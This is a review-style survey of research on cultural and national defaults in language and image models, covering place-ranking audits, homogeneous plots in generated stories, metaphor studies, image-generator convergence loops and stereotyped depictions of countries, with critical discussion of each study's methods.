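There is also evidence that models treat the United States as a default internally. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal states of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model when a prompt about social norms named a country and when it named none. In all three models, naming the United States changed the state less than naming any of the other 74 countries tested. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the model's answers about that country.

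### The silicon gaze audit

In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham report the largest audit of how a model ranks places. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each query named two places and asked which one had more of some quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They also instructed the model to pick one of the two and reply with only its name.

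The queries covered 311 comparisons, from business climate and food to "better vibes" and "smellier people", at four scales:

- 197 countries and territories
- the 50 US states and 27 Brazilian states
- 91 US cities and 79 UK cities
- 73 neighbourhoods in New York, 51 in London and 38 in Rio de Janeiro

Kerche and colleagues asked the model about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other both times. If the two answers differed, the pair counted as a tie. Ranking all the countries on one quality took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries, and scores could range from −196 to 196.

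Ties and refusals together made up about 16 percent of country comparisons. If the model had chosen at random, half of the pairs would have been ties, and most countries would have scored between −20 and 20. Ties and refusals were most common on insulting questions about ugliness, stupidity or laziness, and least common on questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that preference tuning taught the model to avoid judging people but not countries.

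The rankings often favoured rich countries. On the question of where people are smarter, every high-income country was in the top group, along with China and India. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle, and Chad came last. France ranked first for artsy people and for bread, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both.

Similar patterns appeared within countries. In Brazil, the model ranked São Paulo, the Federal District and Minas Gerais among the smartest states and placed Amazonas and Maranhão far lower. When asked which neighbourhoods in New York, London and Rio had more beautiful people, it tended to choose richer ones and those with more white residents.

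Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings by five types of bias.

| Type | Proposed explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The training text contains more material about some places, especially in English | France is first for artsy people |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | High-income countries are "smarter" |
| Averaging | One famous association stands in for a varied culture | Iran is first for poetry |
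| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes | North Korea is "stingiest" and Costa Rica has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something easy to count replaces the quality in question | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because they have many start-ups |

Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the typology is an interpretation. They could not inspect the model's training text, and they did not compare the rankings with income or other statistics. The explanations can also fit opposite results. A shortage of English-language material accounts both for the low ranking of many African countries for artsy people and for Nigeria's high ranking for musicians, because a few famous names dominate the material that exists. To test these explanations, researchers would need an open model whose training text they could search for each association, much as Schwöbel and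 colleagues counted country names in the Pile.

Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, summarise the results as a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. Many of the rankings fit this summary, but Iran ranks high for poetry, Brazil and Nigeria for music, and Costa Rica for "vibes". In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), models' ratings of places on sensitive subjects correlated with infant survival, a stand-in for living standards.

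### What a forced choice can show

In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the audit's forced choices and older models do not reflect how ChatGPT is typically used or how it currently behaves. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the forced-choice format suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of attempts to reduce bias. When they asked ChatGPT through its website for the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria and more than one candidate, but the countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western.

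A forced choice records which option a model prefers, but not how strongly. The audit also used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. A model that chose Germany over Brazil 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 88 percent of the time at 0.1, and a 60 percent preference would become 98 percent. The low temperature also helps explain why the model repeated its choice 97 percent of the time when Kerche and colleagues asked the same question again.

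In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much the format matters. They asked six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about people from the 34 provincial-level regions of China. The models rated each region's people from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness, and chose between pairs of candidates who differed only in region.

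Each model's highest and lowest average trustworthiness ratings for a region were 1 to 1.9 points apart. When the models had to choose which of two people to trust, the most favoured region's win rate was 91 to 100 percentage points higher than the least favoured region's. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap between regions in its ratings but one of the largest in its forced choices. A country can therefore score low in the silicon gaze audit even if the model would describe it only slightly differently from other countries.

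The experiment by Di and colleagues also answers part of OpenAI's objection about older models. Strong regional preferences persisted in models released long after GPT-4o-mini. The models tended to rate people from richer regions as more competent and to choose them more often, especially in choices about work. The models' competence rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 between pairs, so asking a second company's model would rarely change the order much. But the experiment compared regions of one country, so it does not show how current models would rank Chad against France.

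Some models favour people from poorer countries when forced to choose. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, whatever the sender's country. When the models could help only one of two people, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, while two small open models favoured the Global North. The large models mostly helped people from low-income countries, and their preference for the Global South was weak or absent when both countries had similar incomes.

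A preference that appears only when a model has to choose matters under scarcity, for example when an employer uses a model to choose among job applicants, but it may make no difference when the model can help everyone. Generalising from GPT-4o-mini is also risky because large and small models differ. Kerche and colleagues compared it with the larger GPT-4o and found that only 3 percent of choices differed, but they tested a single question, about which places are more LGBTQ+ friendly.

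The audit also used only English prompts. Language may not matter much for broad stereotypes, since Di and colleagues found that trait ratings of Chinese regions stayed largely the same in Chinese and English. It matters more for contested questions, as Kerche and colleagues cite work by Li and co-workers in which models' answers about border disputes changed with the language of the query.

A low ranking for safety is also not necessarily unfair, since some countries are more dangerous than others. There is no accepted measure of "smarter people" or "better vibes", so consistent rankings on those questions are better evidence of stereotyping. Where a factual record exists, researchers can compare the model's answers with it. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and three open models vote as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that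 had failed, then compared the simulated votes with the real ones. The simulated Western members were more supportive of the resolutions than the real ones had been.

In another of their tests, the models had to guess which member had vetoed a resolution that nobody had vetoed, and they mostly named Russia. This is weaker evidence of bias, since a member that often casts vetoes would be a sensible guess.

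### Few countries, but not always Western ones

Models can both repeat the same answers and favour Western countries. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, when asked to recommend travel destinations, all ranked the United States first more often than any other country. ChatGPT also ranked it first for wine regions, and both ChatGPT and Gemini often placed it ahead of France, Italy or Spain. These prompts asked for recommendations rather than a choice between two named places, so they are closer to ordinary use than those in the silicon gaze audit.

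In other tasks, models' answers are narrow but don't favour the West. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models had to pick a successful country and write about it. Depending on the model, the models picked an Asian country 57 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people. People chose North American countries 21 percent of the time and African ones 8 percent. Gemini 1.5 was the only model that ever chose an African country.

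The models in this experiment also never gave the obvious answer, English, when asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next. Most recommended Portuguese or French, whereas 56 percent of people suggested English. Models and US students differed in a similar way when they named a country in the one-word census.

The American lean therefore depends on the question. Models rarely name the United States when simply asked to name a country, but they often supply American laws, dates and phone numbers when a question doesn't specify one. Counting how often models name the United States would miss much of its influence on their answers.

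## Default cultures in generated stories and metaphors

Culture can appear in a story's character names, food and landscape, and also in its plot, which determines what counts as a problem, who solves it and what makes a good ending. A model could change the names for each country and keep the same plot. A model's default culture is the one its output resembles when a request names none. This default could be clear in the model's choice of characters but hard to identify in its plots.

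### One plot for 236 nationalities

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 nationalities. A typical request was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They included "potential" because, without it, the model often summarised existing novels in early tests.

The stories examined mostly share a plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The community faces a modest threat, such as a developer's plans, a drought or a loss of interest in the old ways. The protagonist revives a tradition, often by organising a festival, and the community recovers. Romance is almost absent, and serious conflict usually stays in the background.

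The details vary by country. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train". Twenty of the Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". In the Norwegian stories, a heroine named Freya or Astrid typically meets a forest spirit near a fjord. In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten their traditions until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches them the old dances. Nearly every Palestinian story has an olive tree. Soldiers appear in some of these, but the villagers respond with murals, vigils and tree planting. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village for an education, though many later return.

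Rettberg and Wigers read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled stories from many other countries. They found little new after the first ten stories from each country. They did not read all 11,800 stories, and they don't report what share follows the plot.

### How a story can have local names and a standard plot

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a culture. In templated localisation, the writer puts local names and objects into a fixed narrative. The paper's example is a story about honesty in which a boy stops at a shop after sports practice, receives too much change and returns it. The American version has Mark, baseball and a sandwich, and the Indian version has Biren, cricket and a samosa. In holistic localisation, the culture also shapes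 the events. Biren might instead be a driver in Mumbai who is almost home after a slow trip through traffic when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back.

To measure how much of the adaptation was templated, Bhatt and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o-mini, write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They scored each word by how strongly it was associated with one nationality, then masked the highest-scoring words until a classifier could no longer identify a story's intended nationality. For example, "Mark paid ten dollars for a sandwich" and "Biren paid fifty rupees for a samosa" become identical once the names, numbers, currencies and foods are masked.

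After 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary was masked, depending on the model, the remaining text had more word sequences in common across nationalities than the original stories did. This supports Rettberg and Wigers's reading, using a different prompt and a method that covers every story. But it cannot show where the template came from, because a plot from any country would leave the same shared sequences.

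### Whether the standard plot is American

Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the plot comes from the United States. It resembles Hallmark Channel films, and they cite a *New York Times* analysis in which 40 percent of 424 Hallmark films had a protagonist who returns to her home town. It is nearly the opposite of the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which Askeladden ("Ash Lad") leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of returning.

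Neither comparison is strong evidence. Hallmark films are known for romance, which the generated stories lack, and old folktales may differ just as much from what Norwegian authors write today. Rettberg and Wigers had no matched set of stories by human authors from any country.

Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that the prompt is another possible cause. A model might take "a Norwegian story" to mean a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious subject for one. Stories generated with no nationality in the prompt would help to test this. The researchers generated 50 of them in February 2025 to see the model's default, but their paper does not describe them. If those stories also end with a festival in a small town, the nationality in the prompt cannot be the cause. Other researchers could check this in the published dataset, which includes the stories.

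In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied what newer models write when a prompt gives no details about the story. They gave four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 percent contained the word "lighthouse", 48 percent "keeper" and 27 percent the name "Elias". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88 percent. Clockmakers, bakers and fishermen were also common, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the setting as idyllic and pre-modern.

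This setting is hard to assign to any one country, and it isn't typical of English-language fiction either. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English-language novels. The 11 words were similarly rare in amateur stories from Reddit.

The words were also uncommon in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data Hamilton and Mimno could search. Fewer than 4 percent of the stories in that data contained any of them. The share rose from 3 percent in supervised fine-tuning to 8 percent in preference tuning and 11 percent in reinforcement learning. Much of the other fiction in the data involved copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models toward the safest stories. That could also explain why GPT-4o-mini's stories have so little romance or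 violence, in which case their blandness may come more from a company's caution than from American storytelling.

### Comparisons with human stories

Other studies compare models with human writers. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five recent models. Another model then classified every story on 304 features, such as how far its timeline jumps about. The models' stories more often had tidy, single-threaded plots and spelled out their themes. The human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. The study also ranked stories by how rare their combination of narrative choices was. The average percentile was 0.71 for human stories and 0.49 for the models'.

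*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) similarly found that narratives from ten models were consistently more alike than human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. These two studies are good evidence that models use a narrower range of plots than people do. But neither was designed to compare national traditions, so they don't show which traditions' plots the models favour.

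*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared 54 short texts generated by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with authentic texts from three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. The generated texts' average cosine similarity was 0.55 to 0.66 with the tradition named in the prompt and 0.41 to 0.56 with the other two, so naming a tradition did affect the result. Rathore notes that part of the difference may come from proper names such as Pabuji.

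Each model's average outputs for different traditions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 with each other, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation. Interpreting that range would require a baseline, namely how similar the authentic traditions are to each other on the same measure. Rathore also found that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced texts less similar to the authentic ones than English prompts did. But the authentic texts were in English, so the language of the replies could account for some of that drop.

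To test directly whether a plot is American, researchers would have to give writers in many countries the same request as the models. If American writers often wrote about someone who comes home and saves the town, and writers elsewhere rarely did, the models' reliance on that plot would be a bias toward the United States. If writers everywhere often wrote such stories when asked for one typical of their country, the plot would be a cliché shared by many cultures.

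### A test for a Western default in metaphors

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested more formally which culture the default leans towards. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the concepts of time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or gave no culture. They ran each combination 20 times, producing 600 metaphors, all in English.

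The researchers turned each metaphor into an embedding and averaged the 20 embeddings for each combination. For each concept, they measured whether the average with no culture named was closer to the American average or to another country's. They checked whether the difference could be due to chance with a permutation test, which shuffles the metaphors' labels many times and recalculates the difference after each shuffle. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

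The table lists the comparisons with a significant difference.

| Concept | Default closer to the US than to | Default closer than the US to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

In the right-hand column, the default metaphors were closer to the named country's metaphors than to the American ones. Across all 20 comparisons, the default was significantly closer to the United States in six and to another country in two, with no significant difference in the other 12. It was never significantly closer to the United States than to Japan. These results do not fit a uniform Western default.

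The evidence is stronger for some concepts than for others. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce one or two results at the 5 percent level, and Chang and colleagues mention no correction for this. The three significant results for success and freedom reached only that level, and they include the only two that favoured a country other than the United States. The three for death and the one for time involving Brazil were significant at the 0.1 percent level, so the American lean on those topics is unlikely to be due to chance.

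The model's default metaphors for death could be close to the American average simply because naming the United States in the prompt changes the answer less than naming India or China does, as the study of models' internal states in the previous section also suggested. Their closeness therefore doesn't necessarily reflect an American view of death. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky, an image from the Advaita Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Such distinctive images move the Indian and Chinese averages away from the default, whatever the default is.

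These examples also conflict with Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the model translates a dominant framework into local expressions. The clay pot is a specifically Indian idea, and the problem is that the model repeats it. The study includes no metaphors written by people from the five countries, so it cannot show whether Indians would use the image nearly as often as the model does or consider it a cliché.

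### What Indian readers judged to be wrong

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked people from the cultures concerned to judge generated stories. They first held focus groups with nine people and surveyed 15 others, all of whom read stories set in places they knew. From the participants' comments, the researchers derived seven types of misrepresentation: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors.

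One story had stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar selling chicken, which would violate religious custom. In another, a Hindu temple had a priest called Father Thomas. A third used "rangoli", a word known across India, for floor decorations at a wedding in Kolkata, where people call them "alpana". One reader said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India."

In the main study, 108 people from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages each read five stories set in their own area, some in English and some in their own language. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the 540 stories. The readers marked 2,925 misrepresentations, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88 percent of the stories.

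The 88 percent figure counts errors of spelling, grammar and logic as well as cultural ones. Stories in languages with little text online, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many misrepresentations as stories in English, mostly because of language errors. They had fewer cultural inaccuracies, 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English, partly because they mentioned fewer culturally specific things. A model can therefore avoid such mistakes by writing a generic story. Stories set in small towns and villages had about one more misrepresentation than those set in large cities.

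Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' corrections into 1,683 questions, and the models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Indian languages. On English questions based on errors in their own stories, the models scored between 71 and 87 percent. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since more than two-fifths of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false. Still, the models often seem to know a detail that they get wrong in a story.

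The readers saw no human-written stories, and each generated story had only one reader. A reader asked to look for mistakes might also find a few in a story by an author from another part of India, or even from their own town. The study shows that the generated stories often misrepresent Indian life, but not how much worse they are than human fiction. Some of the errors, such as replacing "alpana" with "rangoli", also shift toward a more widely known Indian culture rather than a Western one.

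### Reports of unwanted defaults from writers

The most direct reports of a Western default come from writers who used Fabula, an experimental writing app from Google DeepMind. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) describe three-hour sessions with 25 writers and performers, held when the app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One participant complained of "Caucasian western culture names", and another said the "first choice always defaulted to white and cisgendered". A third carefully used gender-neutral terms for a character, but the model kept turning the character into "a 40 something white male".

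When one writer asked a model to make a character Muslim, it supplied a "generic Muslim name" and changed nothing else in the story, which closely matches templated localisation.

These reports concern characters whose identity the writers had left open, so they are better evidence of the direction of the defaults than errors in stories about a named place. But Mirowski and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks, did not count how often the defaults occurred, and did not compare the characters with those that human writers invent from the same prompts.

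Some participants also warned that Fabula could reduce non-Western storytelling to decoration on a Western structure. A literature professor contrasted Aristotle's emphasis on cause and effect with the *Nāṭyaśāstra*, a Sanskrit treatise on drama that approaches plot more through emotion. The Western structure may come from the app as much as from the model, because the app's instructions for planning a story draw on Western screenwriting manuals.

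## Convergence and national defaults in generated images

A sentence about a house can leave out its roof, the road outside and the country it stands in, but a picture has to show some of these. An image generator therefore fills in details the user didn't specify, which reveals its tendencies. Researchers have studied these tendencies by letting models work on each other's output without human intervention, and by having people or other models judge which countries the pictures resemble.

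### A game of telephone between two models

In a study published in the journal *Patterns*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected two AI models, Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA, in a loop. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion XL made an image from a short, unusual prompt, LLaVA wrote a caption for it, and Stable Diffusion XL made a new image from the caption. This cycle ran for 100 rounds.

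One prompt described a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. That run ended with a picture of a formal, richly furnished room with nobody in it, as the computer scientist Elgammal (2026) recounts in *‘Visual elevator music’*. Across roughly 1,000 runs, most ended in one of 12 motifs. These included lighthouses, ornate rooms, cities at night, rustic buildings, Gothic cathedrals, pastoral landscapes and European streets in the rain. (Lighthouses also appeared in half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from language models.)

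The pattern held when the researchers changed the amount of randomness, the image generator or the captioning model. When they extended the game to 1,000 rounds, most runs had reached a motif by about round 100 and stayed there, though a few jumped to another several hundred rounds later. The count of 12 motifs depends on how broadly the researchers grouped runs with similar final images, since a cathedral and an ornate room could count as one motif or two. It is more certain that unrelated prompts ended in the same few kinds of scene.

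In other loops, some subjects lasted longer than others. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from photographs of six kinds of subject. From round 10 onward, fewer than 40 percent of the images in the runs that began with a toilet still showed one. Fire hydrants disappeared similarly, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. In *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), a run with GPT-4o's image generator, a newer system, settled on a dog in a frame. The researchers infer that the system associates dogs more strongly with frames than with televisions.

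*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round. This shows how quickly each run stabilised. But runs can stabilise on different images, so evidence of homogenisation requires comparing runs with different starting points, as Hintze and colleagues did.

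### Why the loop converges without retraining

Neither model learns anything during the loop. Elgammal attributes the convergence to the information lost in each conversion. A caption leaves out most of an image's details, and the image generator replaces them with its usual ones. A caption such as "a man at a desk" would permanently drop the peace deal, while "the inside of a Gothic cathedral" is enough to produce another cathedral.

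A calculation shows how this can lead nearly every run to the same subject. Suppose an unusual scene has a 5 percent chance of turning into a cathedral in each round, and a cathedral has a 0.01 percent chance of turning into something else. About 64 percent of runs would show a cathedral after 20 rounds, and 99 percent after 100. Only about 9 percent of the runs that had reached a cathedral would leave it during the next 900 rounds. The probabilities are invented, but they produce the same combination of steady convergence and rare late jumps. They also stay fixed, whereas in recursive training the probabilities change because each new model learns from its predecessor's output.

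Elgammal points out that people also lose details when they describe a picture or draw from a description. To find out how much of the convergence is specific to AI, researchers could have people draw and describe pictures in turn, starting from the same prompts, and count how many kinds of scene they end with.

### How far the loop resembles ordinary use

Elgammal grants that most people never ask a system to keep describing and redrawing its own images. He treats the loop as a test of what the models preserve when nobody intervenes. He also argues that culture increasingly passes through similar conversions, as software summarises images as text, turns text into images and ranks the results. His conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening" goes well beyond the experiment, which did not measure published culture. A person using an image generator can restate the goal, reject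 a bland result and stop after two or three attempts.

Repeating the goal may not be enough. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), researchers told five image editors to change a picture to represent, for example, a traditional house in a particular country. They gave the same instruction five times, each time on the latest version. For most combinations of editor and country, ratings by reviewers from that country fell sharply over the five rounds. These ratings averaged image quality with cultural accuracy, so repeated editing may just have damaged the pictures. But scores on a separate automatic test, based on questions about cultural content, also fell at each step.

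Generators can also return stock images without any loop. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney produced nearly the same picture for dissimilar prompts. One picture showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding words about style changed its appearance but not its subject. This happened when prompts were ambiguous or the model did not recognise them, so it is weak evidence about requests for something familiar.

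### Which country an unspecified prompt resembles

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023), the best-known early test of national defaults, asked 540 people in 27 countries to compare generated images with their own surroundings. Each person rated 80 images of ten things, such as a house, a wedding and a kitchen, from 1 (not at all like those nearby) to 5. DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion generated the images, half from prompts that named the rater's country and half from prompts that named no country.

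| Raters' country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When prompts named no country, the images most resembled the United States, with India close behind. For DALL-E 2 alone, India came first. A country's resemblance score rose with its population (correlation 0.64) but was unrelated to its income per person. The income finding is weak because too few people responded from most poor countries, and South Africa was the only African country in the study. Naming a country in the prompt raised the score for every country, by an average of 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Those prompts also asked for a "typical" example, which may account for part of the gain.

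The American default persists in newer models. *Exposing Blindspots* also tested five recent open generators, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image, on 36 subjects, such as a farmer or a landmark. The researchers grouped the images by appearance and compared how each of six countries' images were spread across the groups. Images from prompts that named no country were closest to the American ones (a similarity of 0.892), and both sets looked more modern than traditional. But the similarity was 0.888 between China and Korea and 0.864 between Kenya and Nigeria, so the models separated their default from the United States about as poorly as they separated those pairs of countries. The comparison also reduced each image to two numbers before grouping, which discards a lot of detail.

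*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found a similar default in how two commercial generators depict people. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people when the prompt specified no ethnicity, but they differed sharply in which gender they favoured.

Ordinary image search is a useful baseline, as search was for written answers. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), a search engine returned a wider range of places than the image generators, with more from Asia and the Middle East. The generators included Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now very old.

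### Stereotypes when the prompt names a country

Naming a country moves the images away from the American default, but often toward a narrow picture of that country. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) examined the clothing in Stable Diffusion's images of people from 16 countries at home, at work, cooking, shopping, hiking and playing sports, with 25 images per prompt. Americans wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. Mexicans wore sombreros to play soccer, to hike and at home, and Egyptians appeared on flights in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs.

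Ghosh and colleagues then compared the images of a person doing each activity with images of a person from the same country with no activity specified. A high similarity score means that specifying the activity changed the images little. The average score was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88.

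The score covers the whole picture, so similar backgrounds could raise it as well as similar clothes. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three rich countries because earlier work had found them closest to the generator's default person. The gap is therefore between two extremes, and countries such as Japan or Poland might fall anywhere between them. The pattern also extends beyond nationality. When a prompt asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, the generator still gave them feathered headgear.

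Generated images also stereotype countries by wealth. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four open models to generate 160,000 images of ten everyday things in 16 countries, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how affluent each scene looked from 1 to 5. Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Among images of cars, 77 percent of those set in Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, and 85 percent of those set in the United States showed paved roads. Some difference is realistic, since these countries differ in wealth, and the study did not compare the ratings with economic statistics for each scene.

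People who know a place can judge what such averages leave out. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), raters assessed images of their own countries. Images for Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed only rural areas and poorer people. A stereotype can also leave out most of a country when it is flattering. Swiss participants recognised stereotypes too, but described them as an idealised picture that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

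### Stereotypes added before the image is made

In many commercial services, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, usually without the user seeing the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They submitted 280 everyday descriptions, such as "a living room", once in English with no country named and again for each of 31 combinations of a place and a language.

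The rewritten prompts for the United States were the closest to those with no country, followed by the ones for the United Kingdom. Language may explain part of this closeness, because the prompts with no country were in English and most of the others were not. The rewriting also added stock details, such as deserts, palms and the thobe (a long robe) to prompts about Saudi Arabia, and sombreros, mariachi bands and cacti to prompts about Mexico.

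The additions were most repetitive for Switzerland and the Nordic contexts, not for poor countries. There, at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96 percent of rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. Germany and Romania were among the least affected, so the results fit a contrast between the United States and most other places better than one between the West and the rest.

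Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures by giving the original and rewritten versions of the same prompts to two open generators that do no rewriting of their own. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to images of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs to those of the United Kingdom. For India, the generators produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This is good causal evidence, though the main experiment covered only four English-speaking countries and one company's rewriting.

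Only part of the stereotyping comes from the rewriting. In the commercial systems' own images, 33 to 46 percent of the distinctive details were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. Still, tests that cover only open generators, including most of those above, can miss stereotypes that a company's software adds. A company could also remove some stereotypes by changing the rewriting, without retraining its image generator.

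### The United States as a city street

The default image of the favoured country can also show only a narrow part of it. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) asked FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for street-view photos of every US state, every state capital and simply "USA", generating 150 images for each. The images reflected some regional geography. Those of Arizona, Nevada and New Mexico, for example, resembled each other, as did those of Colorado, Idaho and Montana. But images for "USA" mostly showed dense city streets.

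Beneduce and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to measure how far each state's images were from the "USA" images. This metric compares the average embedding of each set and the spread around that average. With FLUX, the distance was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii. With Stable Diffusion, it was 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona. The researchers conclude that the models reduce the country to a metropolitan stereotype.

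The rankings only partly fit that conclusion. For FLUX, Oklahoma and Kansas were much closer to "USA" than California and Florida were. An even mixture of images from all the states would also be closer to ordinary-looking states than to Hawaii. To show a loss of variety, researchers would have to compare the spread of the "USA" images with the spread of all the states' images combined. A street-view prompt also favours built-up places, where most Americans live.

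The models depicted some smaller state capitals incorrectly even when the prompt named them. FLUX gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia buildings like those of ancient Greece. Beneduce and colleagues suggest that ambiguous names and scarce training images may be responsible.

### Measuring variety in images

Embeddings are the easiest way to compare images, but they can miss important differences. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tested whether CLIP, a widely used model that makes embeddings of both images and text, could replace their human raters. Given two images, CLIP matched people's choice of the one more representative of a country 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Exposing Blindspots*, a CLIP-based score stayed level or rose slightly while the reviewers' ratings fell. Ghosh and colleagues argue that CLIP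 adds no bias to their clothing comparison because Stable Diffusion uses it too, but this could also mean that the comparison misses the same differences as Stable Diffusion.

Basu, Singh and colleagues instead ask specific questions about each image, such as what a house is made of. Language models write the questions and the possible answers, and Gemini chooses the answers that fit. The score for each question is

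(*e*^*H* − 1)/(*K* − 1),

where *H* is the entropy of the answers, *e*^*H* is their effective number and *K* is the number of possible answers. It runs from 0, when every image has the same answer, to 1, when all answers are equally common. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 99 percent of Egyptian houses out of stone. If the list had five materials and the remaining houses were all brick, the score would be 0.014. With ten materials on the list, the same images would score 0.006, so the result depends on how many options a language model thinks of.

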